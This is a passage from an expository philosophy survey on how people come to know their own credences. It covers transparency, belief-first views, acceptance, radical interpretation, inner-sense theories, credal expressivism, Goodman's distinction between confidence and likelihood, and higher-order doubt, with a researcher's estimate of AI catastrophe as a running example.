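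Tang's most elaborate case is medical rather than mathematical. Callum, a trainee doctor, has evidence about whether a patient's tumour is benign. He is too inexperienced to know what it shows, and his credence that the tumour is benign is 0.5. Siti, a senior doctor whom he trusts, looks at the same evidence, says how likely the tumour is to be benign and hurries off to an emergency. Because of a loud noise, Callum can't tell whether she said "very likely" or "very unlikely". He is now quite sure that the evidential probability is either very high or very low, but his credence stays in the middle, and he knows that it does. If he tried to learn his credence by considering how strongly the evidence supports a benign tumour, he would get no single answer, and either of the two possible answers would be far from his credence.

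A more modest claim would survive these objections. Tang adapts it from Nico Silins, who defended a version for outright belief: when you judge that something is x% likely, your judgement justifies you in believing that you are x% confident of it. This implies nothing about Callum, who makes no such judgement, so it can't explain how he knows his credence. Tang thinks it leaves a large range of self-knowledge unexplained. Some people who do make such a judgement would also be misled by it. If the roulette gambler reads his credence off his judgement about the wheel, he will report the confidence he ought to have in red, not the greater confidence he actually has. Byrne's rule for outright belief can't go wrong in this way because it is self-verifying.

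### If a credence is a belief about probability

The gambler can make this mistake only if his credence is one thing and his belief about the probability is another. Tang assumes that they are different, as most philosophers do. Moon and Jackson, in *Credence*, defend the opposite view, which they call "belief-first". To be 60% confident that it will rain, on this view, just is to believe that rain is 60% likely, and to be fairly confident just is to believe that it is fairly likely. (Only Moon actually holds the view. Jackson has argued against it elsewhere but thinks that philosophers dismiss it too quickly.)

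If they are right, Byrne's rule covers credences unchanged. A woman looks at the clouds, concludes that rain is 60% likely, and infers from this that she *believes* that rain is 60% likely. This second conclusion is true even if she is bad at forecasting, and since the belief is her credence, she now knows her credence. Moon and Jackson themselves make the more cautious claim that people can sometimes introspect what they believe and then infer how confident they are. For example, someone might reason that she thinks the Lakers will probably win, so she must be confident that they will.

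Much of the case for the view comes from the way people talk. Buchanan and Dogramaci, who defend their own version of it, point out that people ordinarily describe someone's credence by saying something like "Willem thinks there's a 90% chance of rain", which sounds like a description of a belief about a chance. They add that nobody asserts things to a degree. A person who says that rain is very likely has not asserted anything more strongly than someone who says it is unlikely. The likelihood has to be part of what she said, and a listener who trusts her will naturally say that he believes what she told him.

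Their other main argument here concerns why people can hardly ever tell exactly how high a credence is. If a credence were an attitude with a certain strength, Buchanan and Dogramaci would expect it to have an exact strength and people to be able to sense it, as they sense exactly how much something hurts even when they can't put it into words. On their view, there is often no exact credence to find. An author can make Sherlock Holmes tall without giving him a particular height, and a person can likewise think that rain is likely without thinking that it is 86% likely. This is an attractive explanation of why "about 10%" is often the best anyone can do. The comparison with pain is less convincing, because it isn't obvious that people do sense exactly how much something hurts.

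Critics have objected that the view makes credences too sophisticated. Keith Frankish argues that young children and animals can be more or less confident of things without having a concept of probability. Moon and Jackson reply that a fairly young child can think that Sally is probably at the mall, might be at home and couldn't be at the North Pole. They suspect that a dog may have a simple concept of this kind too. A bee may always check a place that nearly always has nectar before one that has it half the time, but Moon and Jackson attribute this to mechanisms inside the bee. They see no more reason to call the bee confident than to say that it has beliefs about likelihood.

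### What happens to the forgotten evidence

Moon and Jackson take a credence to be a belief about how likely something is given the believer's own evidence. The problem is that if one person thinks rain is likely on her evidence and another thinks it is unlikely on his, they can both be right, yet they seem to disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci avoid this problem by denying that such beliefs are about anybody's evidence. They use John Perry's distinction between what a belief is about and what it concerns, which is whatever helps determine whether it is true. If two children in different time zones both believe that it is noon, which of them is right depends on the time zones, even though neither has thought about time zones. Similarly, whether it is correct to believe that rain is likely depends on a body of evidence, which the believer need not be thinking about.

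This gives them a good reply to Tang's case of the forgotten conversation. He can't reconstruct his evidence, but he doesn't need to, because he can remember that the claim is about 70% likely, just as Byrne remembers where Obama was born. The method fails here only if he asks himself how likely the claim is on the evidence he now has, and people rarely frame the question that way.

The reply works less well for someone who notices that his evidence is gone. Buchanan and Dogramaci hold that people should judge every claim about probability by the evidence they now have, including claims they accepted earlier. If Tang judges his 70% this way, he seems bound to give it up, but it isn't clear that he should. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that people should keep beliefs that their earlier evidence supported even if their later evidence does not.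 Otherwise, he says, their beliefs would foreseeably become less accurate, and they could make themselves more confident of pleasant things by tampering with their own evidence. If he is right, a reasonable person can be 70% confident while knowing that his present evidence does not support that figure. He would be misled about his credence if he tried to learn it by considering that evidence.

Buchanan and Dogramaci can allow for such a person. They distinguish believing that something is likely from believing that it is likely on one's evidence, and identify only the first with a credence. The gambler might believe both that red is likely and that his evidence makes red no more likely than before. They consider this combination irrational but possible.

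In the blog post *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, Schwarz replies that this still ties credence too closely to evidence. He imagines someone who says that she is confident of a claim and accepts bets on it, but judges that its evidential probability is low, given her evidence and any other relevant evidence. She may be making a mistake, but he argues that we can make sense of her, which we could not do if having a credence simply meant having a belief about evidential probability. Bayesians such as Carnap thought that people's credences *ought* to match the support their evidence provides, and Ramsey and de Finetti did not accept even that.

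Schwarz thinks the view can be repaired by leaving evidence out. Someone who is 70% confident would then believe that the probability is 70%, and this belief would be correct relative to any assignment of probabilities that gives the claim 70%. But he questions what sort of belief this is, since ordinary beliefs represent the world as being one way or another and this one does not. Perhaps we can understand it only if we already know what a credence is. This would be a particular problem for the transparency method. If "the claim is 70% likely" doesn't represent the world as being any way, a person who answers "how likely is it?" is not considering the world, and Tang's original point about the meaning of "likely" applies again.

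### Evidence that you cannot read

Ida's mathematical statement and Callum's tumour are examples of what philosophers call inscrutable evidence, where a person knows that her evidence points strongly one way but cannot tell which way. Someone might think this about the arguments over AI catastrophe. Many philosophers think that such cases refute the view that credences are beliefs about evidential probability. *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* (Lennertz, 2025) discusses one that Jason Konek published in 2016. A well-informed mathematician tells Amy that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true. Amy has no idea whether the claim is true, so she is 50% confident that the package has arrived. But she knows that her evidence settles the matter, so she knows that the evidential probability is either 0 or 1.

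In Lennertz's example, the mathematical claim is that the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3, and Amy's package has arrived if and only if this is true. She knows that a prime of this size must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but she hasn't done the calculation. It is easy, because the last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the order 2, 4, 8, 6. Dividing 82,589,933 by 4 leaves a remainder of 1, so this power ends in 2 and the prime ends in 1. The package has therefore arrived, and on the strict definition the evidential probability that it had arrived was 1 all along, even though Amy was being sensible when she was 50% confident.

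Moon and Jackson would say that Amy does believe that delivery is 50% likely, in the ordinary sense of "likely". They illustrate this sense with Fred, who wonders whether 567 × 123 = 69,741. Before working it out, he says that it is very unlikely but possible. After finding that the equation is true, he says that it is very likely. Both remarks seem correct when he makes them, though the equation was true all along. Fred can likewise think that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes) is as likely to be true as false given his evidence, while knowing that its objective probability is 0 or 1.

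This seems a fair account of how people talk, and it answers Tang's mathematical case if Ida uses "likely" as Fred does. When she says that the probability must be 1 or 0, she is using a stricter notion, on which a person's evidence supports everything that follows from it, including things she could never work out. The ordinary notion is hard to define. One rough definition that Moon and Jackson offer, without committing themselves to it, is how confident an ideal thinker would be in the same situation. But an ideal thinker would know whether Ida's statement is true, so on this definition the probability is again 1 or 0. The notion has to take account of what Ida can work out. Amy can then reach 50% by noting that two of the four possible digits would mean delivery. It is less clear what Ida could point to that makes her statement 70% likely rather than 60%. If she settles on 70% because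 that is how sure she feels, she is no longer learning her credence by considering mathematics.

Moon and Jackson have a further reply for cases like Callum's. They describe Sally, who has very complicated evidence about some claim. A trustworthy genie tells her that this evidence either strongly confirms the claim or strongly disconfirms it. They argue that Sally is unsure only about her original evidence. Her total evidence, which includes the genie's remark and the fact that she can't read the rest, supports the claim and its negation equally, so she will think the claim is about 50% likely. Buchanan and Dogramaci agree and add the case of a meteorologist who knows that a drug has disrupted her ability to interpret her data. The data make rain either very likely or very unlikely, but she also has to take the drug into account, so she may be right to think rain is 50% likely.

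Tang answered this reply in advance, in a footnote. He argues that Callum learns from Siti's half-heard remark only that the tumour is either very likely or very unlikely to be benign, which adds little or nothing to Callum's evidence. If the scans and notes strongly support a benign tumour, they still do so when combined with the remark.

Which side is right depends on whether Callum's inexperience affects how strongly his evidence supports the diagnosis or only how well he can judge that support. Buchanan and Dogramaci admit that this is controversial. If they are right that his inexperience affects the support, Callum can reach 50% by considering the scans and his own limited training. That still counts as looking outward, because Siti could judge his training as well as he can, and probably better. If Tang is right, the case stands. Callum might also insist on Tang's reading and say,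 "I know how confident I am, but I'm asking what these scans show, and it isn't fifty-fifty."

### Accepting a probability without believing it

Lennertz thinks defenders of the view should grant that Amy does not believe delivery is 50% likely. In *Credences are Beliefs about Probabilities*, he defended the view as a claim about belief, but he now points out that the thesis only requires a credence to be some kind of *thought* about evidential probability. Philosophers attribute a credence of 0.5 to Amy because she would bet at even odds that the package has arrived and, if she were on holiday, would trouble her neighbour to go and look. Lennertz thinks she would do these things because she *accepts* that delivery is 50% likely.

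To accept a claim, in this sense, is to rely on it for some purpose, whether or not you think it is true. Someone who wants to know where a water balloon will land can accept Newton's laws for the calculation while believing that Einstein improved on them. Lennertz takes the idea from Michael Bratman, who contrasted it with belief in 1992. Beliefs aim at the truth, stay the same from one task to the next, are not normally under a person's direct control, and should fit together. What she accepts can vary with the task and depend on what is useful. She can often choose it, and it need not fit what she accepts for another purpose.

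Newton's laws are very nearly right about water balloons, but people also accept claims they know might lead them to the wrong answer. Zelda, who has complicated opinions about tipping, calculates that her table of five owes the waiter $45, then rechecks and gets $55, and keeps alternating between the two. With time running out on her parking meter, she accepts that the tip is $50 and tells everyone to add $10, though she is sure that $50 is wrong. Lennertz says Amy is in the same position when she treats a probability as 50% while knowing that it is either 0% or 100%.

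Lennertz considers two ways to develop this. On the first, accepting a probability is a way of having a credence, so Amy has a credence of 0.5 after all. This fits the tradition of defining credences by how people act. On the second, only beliefs about probability are credences, so Amy has no credence of 0.5, and we think she has one because she acts as if she did.

He tentatively leans towards the alternative. The belief-first view has the attraction of explaining why credences should obey the laws of probability. On this view, credences that break these laws are beliefs that cannot all be true. The explanation is weaker for acceptance. If Amy accepts both that delivery is 45% likely and that it is 55% likely, she has contradicted herself, but she would phone the neighbour on either figure. She would get into trouble only if someone offered her a bet at even odds, and if nobody does, it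 is hard to call her irrational.

Whichever option he takes, Lennertz can still claim that credences are thoughts about probability, but it does not follow that people can know these credences by considering the world. Suppose that Amy's acceptance is a credence. When she considers how likely it is that the package has arrived, she concludes that it is either certain or impossible. She can learn that she believes this by following Byrne's rule. She can't get to 50% this way, because she does not believe that delivery is 50% likely. She presumably knows that she accepts that it is 50% likely because she decided to accept it. Tang mentions a similar account of intentions, on which people know what they intend by ascribing to themselves what they have decided to do. He notes that this account does not appeal to transparency.

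Amy could instead ask what probability she should work with. That question directs her attention outward, to the possible digits, the bet and the neighbour, but it is about what to do, and the answer may change with the task. Callum might work with 50% when he privately guesses how the biopsy will turn out. When he decides how soon to book it, he might treat the tumour as probably malignant, because a delay could do far more harm than an unnecessary rush. If both probabilities are credences, he has no single degree of confidence in the diagnosis for the question to reveal.

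Suppose that Amy and Callum have no credence of 0.5 because they have no such belief. Then Callum's case is not a counterexample to the method, because he has no such credence for it to miss. But Callum would say that he is about 50% confident, and so would almost anyone in his place. On this view they would all be wrong about themselves, and would be wrong whenever they acted on a middling probability that they did not believe. It seems more plausible that Callum knows how confident he is and that he did not find out by considering the scans.

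Appealing to acceptance does not help with Tang's forgotten conversation. Someone who is still 70% confident of something he heard years ago thinks it is probably true, even if he can no longer find anything in his evidence to support it. He has not adopted the 70% figure just to do a calculation.

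## Learning a credence by inner detection, from behaviour or from words

Callum knows that he is about 50% confident, and he does not seem to have learned this from the scans. He might have inferred it from his behaviour, as a colleague could conclude that he is unsure after noticing that he has ordered a biopsy but not yet spoken to the family. Dogramaci reports that philosophers who model belief with probabilities have long held roughly the view that people have no special access to their own credences and find out about them as they find out about anyone else's. He thinks this is wrong and looks for a better account among existing theories of introspection.

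### Inferring a credence from behaviour

David Lewis developed the traditional view most fully. His *Radical Interpretation* (1974) imagines an investigator who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl but nothing about his mind. She knows how Karl moves, what light and sound reach him, and how he would have moved in other circumstances. From this she has to work out what he believes and desires, and how strongly.

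She relies on the common-sense theory of what people are like. Under one part of it, which Lewis calls the Rationalization Principle, she looks for beliefs and desires that would give Karl good reasons for what he does. Lewis makes this precise with decision theory. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the person's credence in that outcome. She should attribute credences and values to Karl that give his behaviour at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could have done. Under the Principle of Charity, she should also credit him with roughly the opinions that would be reasonable for someone with his history of evidence. People can use this theory without being able to state it, just as they follow rules of grammar they couldn't write down, a comparison Elliott (2023) makes in *Radical Misinterpretation*.

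Lewis wrote that he was asking how the physical facts determine what is in Karl's mind, not how anyone could find out about it. Dogramaci reads the theory as also explaining how people know their own credences. This is a natural extension, because anyone who can apply the theory to Karl can apply it to herself. Callum would then learn his own credences in the way that Byrne's woman learns from her driving that she likes Thai food. He would have more evidence about them than his colleague has, but it would be of the same kind.

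### Two sets of credences behind the same choices

A single choice reveals little about someone's credences. A woman who takes an umbrella may be fairly confident of rain, or she may think it unlikely but hate getting wet. Theorists hoped that a large enough set of choices would separate these explanations, and Ramsey proved the first of many "representation theorems" that seem to show it would. A typical theorem applies to anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, such as preferring A to C if she prefers A to B and B to C. For such a person, there is exactly one set of credences obeying the probability axioms, and one set of values apart from the choice of scale, on which she always prefers the option with the highest expected utility.

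The weakness is the assumption that credences obey the probability axioms. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that, without it, many other sets of credences fit the same preferences.

Suppose Nora and Beth would each pay up to $100 to insure against the same flood, which would cost each of them $1,000. Nora's credence in a flood is 0.1, and she multiplies the loss by her credence. Beth's credence is only 0.01, but she weights each possibility by the square root of her credence in it. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1, so she too values the insurance at $100. If the two women have the same desires, and each of Beth's credences is the square of Nora's, they will agree about every choice they face, even though Nora is ten times as confident of a flood.

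A representation theorem assigns Nora's credences to both Nora and Beth, because Beth's break the rules of probability. Beth's credence is 0.01 that there will be a flood and 0.81 (0.9 squared) that there won't, and these don't add up to 1. But the theorem's assignment is no evidence that Beth's credence in a flood is really 0.1. Meacham and Weisberg remark that one could represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never tires, even though it is a machine.

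Choices can leave credences open even when the person obeys the axioms and maximises expected utility. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, gives an example based on an argument of Lewis's own. To make it concrete, suppose that a distant galaxy might be in any of three conditions, and that nothing Karl will ever see or do depends on which. Here are two interpretations of him:

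| Condition | Credence (first) | Value (first) | Credence (second) | Value (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 7 |
| B | 0.2 | 6 | 0.3 | 7 |
| C | 0.3 | 9 | 0 | 5 |

Karl can't act on one of these possibilities without the others, so his choices depend only on his total credence in the three and their credence-weighted average value. The total is 0.6 on both interpretations. The average is (0.3 + 1.2 + 2.7) ÷ 0.6 = 7 on the first and (2.1 + 2.1 + 0) ÷ 0.6 = 7 on the second. Karl would therefore behave identically on both, even though he considers C the most likely of the three on the first interpretation and is certain that it is false on the second.

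Lewis knew about this problem, and his solution was Charity, the principle that when two interpretations fit equally well, the investigator should prefer the more reasonable one. Dogramaci doubts that this will satisfy anyone who was worried by the problem. Beth *might* have credences that obey the axioms, but we would still need a reason to think that she does. Giving her a range of credences instead of a single number would not help, since nothing in her behaviour would justify including 0.01 in the range.

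This argument defeats the claim that behaviour settles what a person's credences are. It is weaker against the claim that people learn about credences from behaviour, because evidence can be useful without being conclusive, and Callum's colleague may well be right about him. But Beth's case is fairly realistic. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979 that people often give small probabilities more weight than a strict calculation would. Someone who did this and inferred her credences from the insurance she buys would conclude that she thinks floods are far more likely than she actually does. Emotions can also make behaviour misleading. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk.

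### An inner detector

If Callum does not infer his credence, he may detect it. David Armstrong and others hold that the human brain happens to contain mechanisms that register its own mental states, much as eyes and ears register the outside world. When these mechanisms work, being in a state causes a person to believe, without reasoning, that she is in it. Byrne objected to such a separate faculty because nobody seems to lose it while keeping their other faculties.

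The theory extends easily to credences. A brain that can detect beliefs might also detect how strong they are, if people have what Dogramaci calls "the deluxe version of the self-scanner". A more basic scanner might register only that one belief is stronger than another. The detector need not work through feelings, so Ramsey's point about feelings does not rule it out. Tang's cases do not count against it either, because a detector would respond to Callum's middling confidence however badly he understood the scans.

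But this flexibility means the theory predicts very little. It is compatible with people knowing their credences to two decimal places and with their knowing only how those credences rank. It also allows the detector to be badly calibrated, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high. We would have to find out by experiment whether people have such a detector and how good it is.

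### A link built into the state

Other philosophers hold a constitutive account, defended by Sydney Shoemaker, on which part of believing something is being disposed to believe that you believe it. A belief and the person's awareness of it are then not as separate as a fire and a smoke alarm. Dogramaci sees no obstacle to saying the same about credences. Part of being 10% confident of a flood would be a disposition to think you are about that confident. On a comparative version, part of being surer of a flood than of an earthquake is being disposed to believe that you are.

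People could still make mistakes, because dispositions do not always show. A fragile glass wrapped in foam doesn't break when someone drops it, and a researcher who is tired or eager to please an interviewer might fail to ascribe to herself the credence she has. It would be harder to make sense of someone who was 10% confident of catastrophe but had no tendency to think she was, even when rested, honest and attentive. The detector theory can say that her detector is broken, whereas on the constitutive account she lacks part of what it takes to have the credence.

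If Dogramaci is right that people cannot honestly report exact numbers outside a casino, presumably nobody is disposed to ascribe to herself a credence of 0.10 in catastrophe rather than 0.11. On the simplest version of the constitutive account, it follows that nobody has one of these credences rather than the other. Both this account and the detector theory fit the researcher's "about 10%", but only the detector theory allows that she has an exact credence, which her detector registers too roughly for her to identify.

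The two theories' implications for very young children are less clear. A child may be surer that her mother is in the kitchen than that her father is at work, but she may not yet have the concept of being sure. A detector could be idle until she acquires that concept. The constitutive account seems to imply that she either already has the concept or has no credences.

### Interpreting yourself

Peter Carruthers thinks philosophers have credited people with too much access to their own attitudes. In the passages Dogramaci quotes, he argues that people understand themselves with the same mental system they use to understand others. This system receives only sensory information, including what a person sees, hears and feels in her body, her mental images and her inner speech. It has no access to her beliefs and desires, which work in the background, so she has to work out what she thinks by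 interpreting the sensory information. Carruthers calls this the interpretive sensory-access theory, and supports it partly with experiments in which people misreport their own attitudes.

When the journalist asks the researcher about AI, the words "we'll probably muddle through" run through her head. She notices a knot in her stomach and remembers that she has just started a pension. On this account, she would infer from these clues how worried she is, as she might for a friend who told her the same things.

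This resembles Lewis's picture, except that much of the evidence is private. Nobody else can hear her inner speech, and Carruthers grants that she understands it without having to work out what the words mean. She therefore has peculiar access to her credences. Carruthers would not call this introspection, because he reserves that word for direct access, but Dogramaci accepts any method that other people cannot use.

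A person's words may be poor evidence of her credence. Carruthers thinks that speech, whether silent or aloud, is an action like any other, so several motives can influence it at once. For example, a person who wants to be brave may tell herself that all will be well. He thinks that such a motive can influence what she says even when she is sincere.

It is also hard to see how anyone could learn from a knot in her stomach that her credence is 10% and not 30%. Dogramaci suggests that she pay attention to the words.

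### The words people find themselves using

His proposal depends on credal expressivism, which Eric Swanson and Seth Yalcin developed. Someone who says "Birds fly" is talking about birds, not herself, but she also expresses her belief that they fly. According to credal expressivists, someone who says "Ed is probably late" similarly expresses a fairly high credence that Ed is late. Terms such as "might", "certainly" and "there's a slim chance" express other degrees of credence.

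If so, these words are evidence about the speaker's credence. The evidence isn't conclusive, since people can be insincere, but Dogramaci needs to assume only that what someone says is some indication of the state it expresses.

Someone who accepts Carruthers's theory can use this idea directly. A woman who finds herself silently saying "There will probably be a war" takes this as a sign that she is fairly confident of war. Dogramaci offers defenders of the transparency method a slightly different version, in which the belief that something is likely is the same state as a high credence in it. Stephen Schiffer described credences this way in 2003. On his account, Sally's credence of 0.5 that she left her glasses in her office is her belief that there is a fifty-fifty chance they are there, and her credence of 0.32 that she will pass her number theory course is her belief that she is somewhat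 unlikely to pass. Someone who concludes that there will probably be a war can then use Byrne's rule to learn that her credence in war is high.

This sounds like Moon's belief-first view, but the order of explanation is different. Schiffer and the expressivists start with the credence and treat talk of likelihood as a way of putting it into words. Tang's complaint about expressivism therefore seems right about the version for defenders of transparency, but it does not apply to the version based on inner speech, in which the woman is listening to herself rather than looking outward.

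Inner speech also does better with the cases Tang used against the transparency method. The man who has forgotten his evidence will still find himself saying that the claim is "pretty likely", and Callum will find himself saying that "it could go either way". But Callum may also say to himself that the tumour is "either very likely or very unlikely to be benign". He has to recognise that this remark is about the scans and that only the first expresses his credence. The words themselves do not mark this difference, so he needs some skill at interpreting himself, as Carruthers would expect.

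Dogramaci admits that a person can learn in this way only about attitudes that she puts into words. He doesn't consider this a serious problem, because people may well have many beliefs that are very hard to uncover. Still, someone could miss a fear that she never articulates. The opposite danger, that she attributes to herself a credence she doesn't have, seems greater where people talk about a subject constantly. If everyone in the researcher's office says "ten percent", the phrase may come to mind when she thinks about AI whether or not she is 10% confident.

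### Ratios and sums on a die

A word like "probably" gives only a rough idea of a credence. To know more, a person needs access to what Dogramaci calls cardinal structure, meaning how much her credences differ as well as which is higher. Meacham and Weisberg argue that the size of these differences explains things that the order of credences alone cannot. For example, nobody has to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 being 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. Choosing between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one takes a little longer, presumably because the two credences are so close. Meacham and Weisberg add that introspection also suggests that some differences in certainty are greater than others.

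Nora and Beth show why a person could not learn these facts from her preferences, even if she knew all her preferences perfectly. Both rank every possibility in the same order, but Nora is nine times as sure of no flood as of a flood (0.9 against 0.1), while Beth is eighty-one times as sure (0.81 against 0.01).

Dogramaci thinks words are a better guide, and illustrates this with a die. Suppose a man finds himself thinking that the die is "twice as likely to come up 1 to 6 as to come up even". According to the expressivist, this reveals that his credence in a number from 1 to 6 is twice his credence in an even number. He is certain that the die will land on one of its six faces. If certainty is 1, he can work out that his credence in an even number is 0.5 without having to find "0.5" anywhere in his mind.

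Sums are harder to detect than ratios, and they matter because of the additivity axiom, which requires a person's credence that one of several incompatible things will happen to equal the sum of her credences in each. It would be odd to claim that one can simply feel three credences adding up to a fourth. But the man can work out from ratios that his credences obey the axiom. He also thinks that "the chance of a 2 is a third of the chance of an even number", and he thinks the same about a 4 and a 6. If his credence in an even number is *e*, his credence in each of these three results is *e* ÷ 3, and together they add up to *e*. Since *e* is 0.5, he can also work out that his credence in a 2 is one sixth.

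Ordinary language can express a good deal about a speaker's credences. Swanson points out that people say things like "five to one", which implies a credence of about 0.83 in someone whose credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1. They also say that it is "between two and three times likelier" that it rained than that it snowed, which might express a credence with no exact value. He also finds a way to express a conditional credence, a credence in one thing on the supposition of another. A host might say, "However likely it is that Ruth will come, it's just as likely that she'll come and bring the dog." The host's credence that she will come with the dog then equals his credence that she will come at all, so on the supposition that she comes, he is certain that she will bring the dog.

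Dogramaci thinks it obvious that nobody's credences all obey the axioms, since that would take superhuman logical abilities, so he does not claim that people can establish in this way that theirs do. He also accepts that introspection is less clear, and no doubt less reliable, for finer gradations, and that he has no account of cases in which credences don't divide neatly. Suppose a football fan thinks that the home side will probably win and that the visitors have an outside chance. It is unclear how she could tell that her credence that one side or the other will win equals the sum of her credences in each, because she has no equal parts to count, as she would have with a die.

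An AI catastrophe is more like the match than the die. The researcher may be able to say that catastrophe is much less likely than a good outcome, but the future doesn't divide into equally likely outcomes as a die roll does. Even the die is a weaker example than it seems, because anyone who has learned some arithmetic knows to say "one in six". A gambler who has not seen a 2 all evening may say it too, while feeling that a 2 is due. People state probabilities most precisely where they have learned what to say, and in those cases their words may be a poorer guide to their own credences.

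Expressivism also faces a problem like the one Dogramaci raised for Lewis. Different sets of credences can produce the same choices, and presumably they can produce the same remarks too. One person might say "twice as likely" when one of his credences is twice the other, while another says it when the ratio is four to one. A defender of expressivism can reply that the second person is misusing the phrase, since it expresses a ratio of two to one. But then knowing one's credences from one's words depends on using the words correctly, and it isn't obvious how anyone could check that. Dogramaci concludes only that people can introspect cardinal structure if such remarks reliably indicate it.

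Dogramaci ends by suggesting that knowledge of other people's credences depends on knowledge of one's own. This reverses Lewis's picture, on which people understand themselves in the same way as they understand others. When a colleague says "probably", the listener needs some reason to think that they both mean the same thing by it, and she has one if the two of them are alike in relevant ways. Dogramaci draws support from research on how people understand other minds, in which several theorists now agree that people start by assuming that others share their attitudes and then correct for differences in circumstances.

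### Whether "how confident" and "how likely" ask the same thing

Dogramaci treats "degree of belief", "confidence", "credence" and "subjective probability" as names for a single ordinary notion. Most philosophers do the same, and would regard "How confident are you that it will rain?" and "How likely do you think it is to rain?" as the same question. Jeremy Goodman, in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities* (2024), argues that the two questions differ in ordinary English.

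His main example is a race between Petra, Quinn and Rita. Bob has bet on Quinn. Alice tells him that Carl, an experienced coach, thinks that Petra will win. Bob could sensibly ask how confident Carl is that Petra will win, or how likely Carl thinks it is that Quinn will win. But it would be odd to ask, "How confident is he that Quinn will win?" The question seems to assume that Carl has some confidence that Quinn will win, when Bob has just heard that Carl expects Petra to win. If confidence and judged likelihood were the same, the two questions about Quinn should sound equally natural.

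Goodman concludes that a person who thinks a claim is false has no degree of confidence in it, not even a low one. He also argues for the stronger claim that people have degrees of confidence only in what they think is true. Part of his case is that it sounds wrong to say "She's confident that he'll win, but I wouldn't go so far as to say that she thinks he will." Being confident of something seems to require thinking it, but judging it likely does not, however high the probability. For example, someone with a lottery ticket may know exactly how likely she is to lose without thinking that she will lose.

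A person can think something that she considers improbable. Someone who gives Novak Djokovic a 25% chance of winning Wimbledon can truthfully say, "I'm not sure, but I think Djokovic will win," as long as she doesn't think anyone else is more likely to. Her degree of confidence that he will win is then 25%.

This also helps explain why the two questions usually seem equivalent. People mostly ask how confident someone is after she has offered an answer, even if it is only her best guess. If she says that the capital of Spain is either Madrid or Barcelona, Goodman's theory gives the same figure for how confident she is of this and how likely she thinks it is.

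Roughly, the theory starts with the possible answers to a question, ranked from most to least likely. Someone's degree of confidence in a claim is the total probability of the answers that come before the first one on which the claim is false. Suppose Carl gives Petra a 50% chance of winning, Quinn 30% and Rita 20%. He is 50% confident that Petra will win and 80% confident that Petra or Quinn will, which matches how likely he thinks each claim is. He thinks it 70% likely that Petra or Rita will win, but he is only 50% confident of it, because the claim is false if Quinn, who is second on the list, wins. He has no degree of confidence that Quinn will win, because that claim is false on the first answer, Petra.

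Goodman has other evidence that confidence does not behave like a probability. Juan thinks it 90% likely that he weighs at least 75 kilos and 90% likely that he weighs at most 77, so he should think it 80% likely that his weight is between the two. If being confident only required a likelihood above some threshold between 80% and 90%, he could be confident of each limit without being confident that his weight lies between them. But saying this about anyone sounds almost contradictory.

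These arguments depend on what sounds right to English speakers. Most of the people Goodman consulted shared his judgements about the main examples, but he warns that some readers will not, especially those who have long used "confident" as a technical term. He leaves open whether the word has two meanings. The oddness of Bob's question could also have a more modest explanation. "How enthusiastic is he about Quinn?" would sound strange too if Carl had just dismissed Quinn's chances, but this would not show that Carl's enthusiasm has no degree, since it may just be very low. Still, the race example shows that people hear the two questions differently, and this difference matters when someone asks them about an unlikely event.

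Someone who thinks that AI will not cause a catastrophe may still think there is a 5% chance that it will. If a journalist asks how confident she is that AI will cause one, she may reply, "I'm not. I don't think it will." The journalist would be wrong to record this as a probability of zero. If Goodman is right, she has no degree of confidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, and she could search her mind for such confidence and correctly find none. The 5% is her answer to how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, and this is what philosophers mean by her credence.

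## Whether anyone can be certain of their own credence

Someone who says that a catastrophe is 5% likely may wonder how sure she is that 5% is her credence. Her answer would be a higher-order credence, which is a credence about one's own credence. It should usually be below 1, because people make mistakes about their own minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives the example of Kate, whose therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. Kate believes him, although in fact she trusts her mother.

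Kate still trusts her mother after making this mistake. But according to an argument that goes back to David Hume, being unsure of a credence is enough to change it.

### How doubt might wear a credence away

Hume argued in 1739 that anyone who judges something to be probable should remember that her judgement might be faulty, and become less confident. She should then doubt her estimate of how faulty it is, and so on until she has no confidence left. Parent (2025), in *Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, applies this argument to credences. Parent argues that if a person has a credence of 0.95 in some claim, and judges that she does but isn't certain of it, then by a standard rule of conditionalization her credence in the claim drops below 0.95. It can drop again if she is unsure of her higher-order credence, and again if she is unsure of her credence about that.

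Whether it drops depends on what else she thinks her credence might be. Suppose she is 90% sure that it is 0.95 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.5. The probability axioms then require her credence in the claim to equal the sum of two products:

- 0.9 × her credence in the claim, given that her credence in it is 0.95
- 0.1 × her credence in the claim, given that her credence in it is 0.5

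A popular principle, which David Christensen calls Self-Respect, supplies the missing values. Under this principle, your credence in a claim, conditional on your having credence x in it, should be x. Her credence is then the average of the credences she might have, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, which comes to (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.905.

Doubt balanced around 0.95 does not change the average. If the woman is 80% sure that her credence is 0.95 and gives 10% each to 0.92 and 0.98, the average is still 0.95. Doubt can also raise a low credence. A researcher who is 90% sure that her credence in catastrophe is 0.1, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.5, gets an average of 0.14. High credences are more likely to fall because there is little room above them. To offset a 10% chance that her credence is 0.5, the woman at 0.95 would have to give the remaining 90%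 to a credence of 1.

Further rounds of doubt need not lower her credence as much as Hume feared. Suppose she also thinks there is a 10% chance that her higher-order credence is 0.5 rather than 0.9. Averaging lowers it to 0.86, which lowers her credence in the original claim to 0.887. Adding the same doubt one level up lowers her credence in the claim to 0.880, and adding it at the next level lowers it to 0.877. However many levels she adds, it stays above 0.875.

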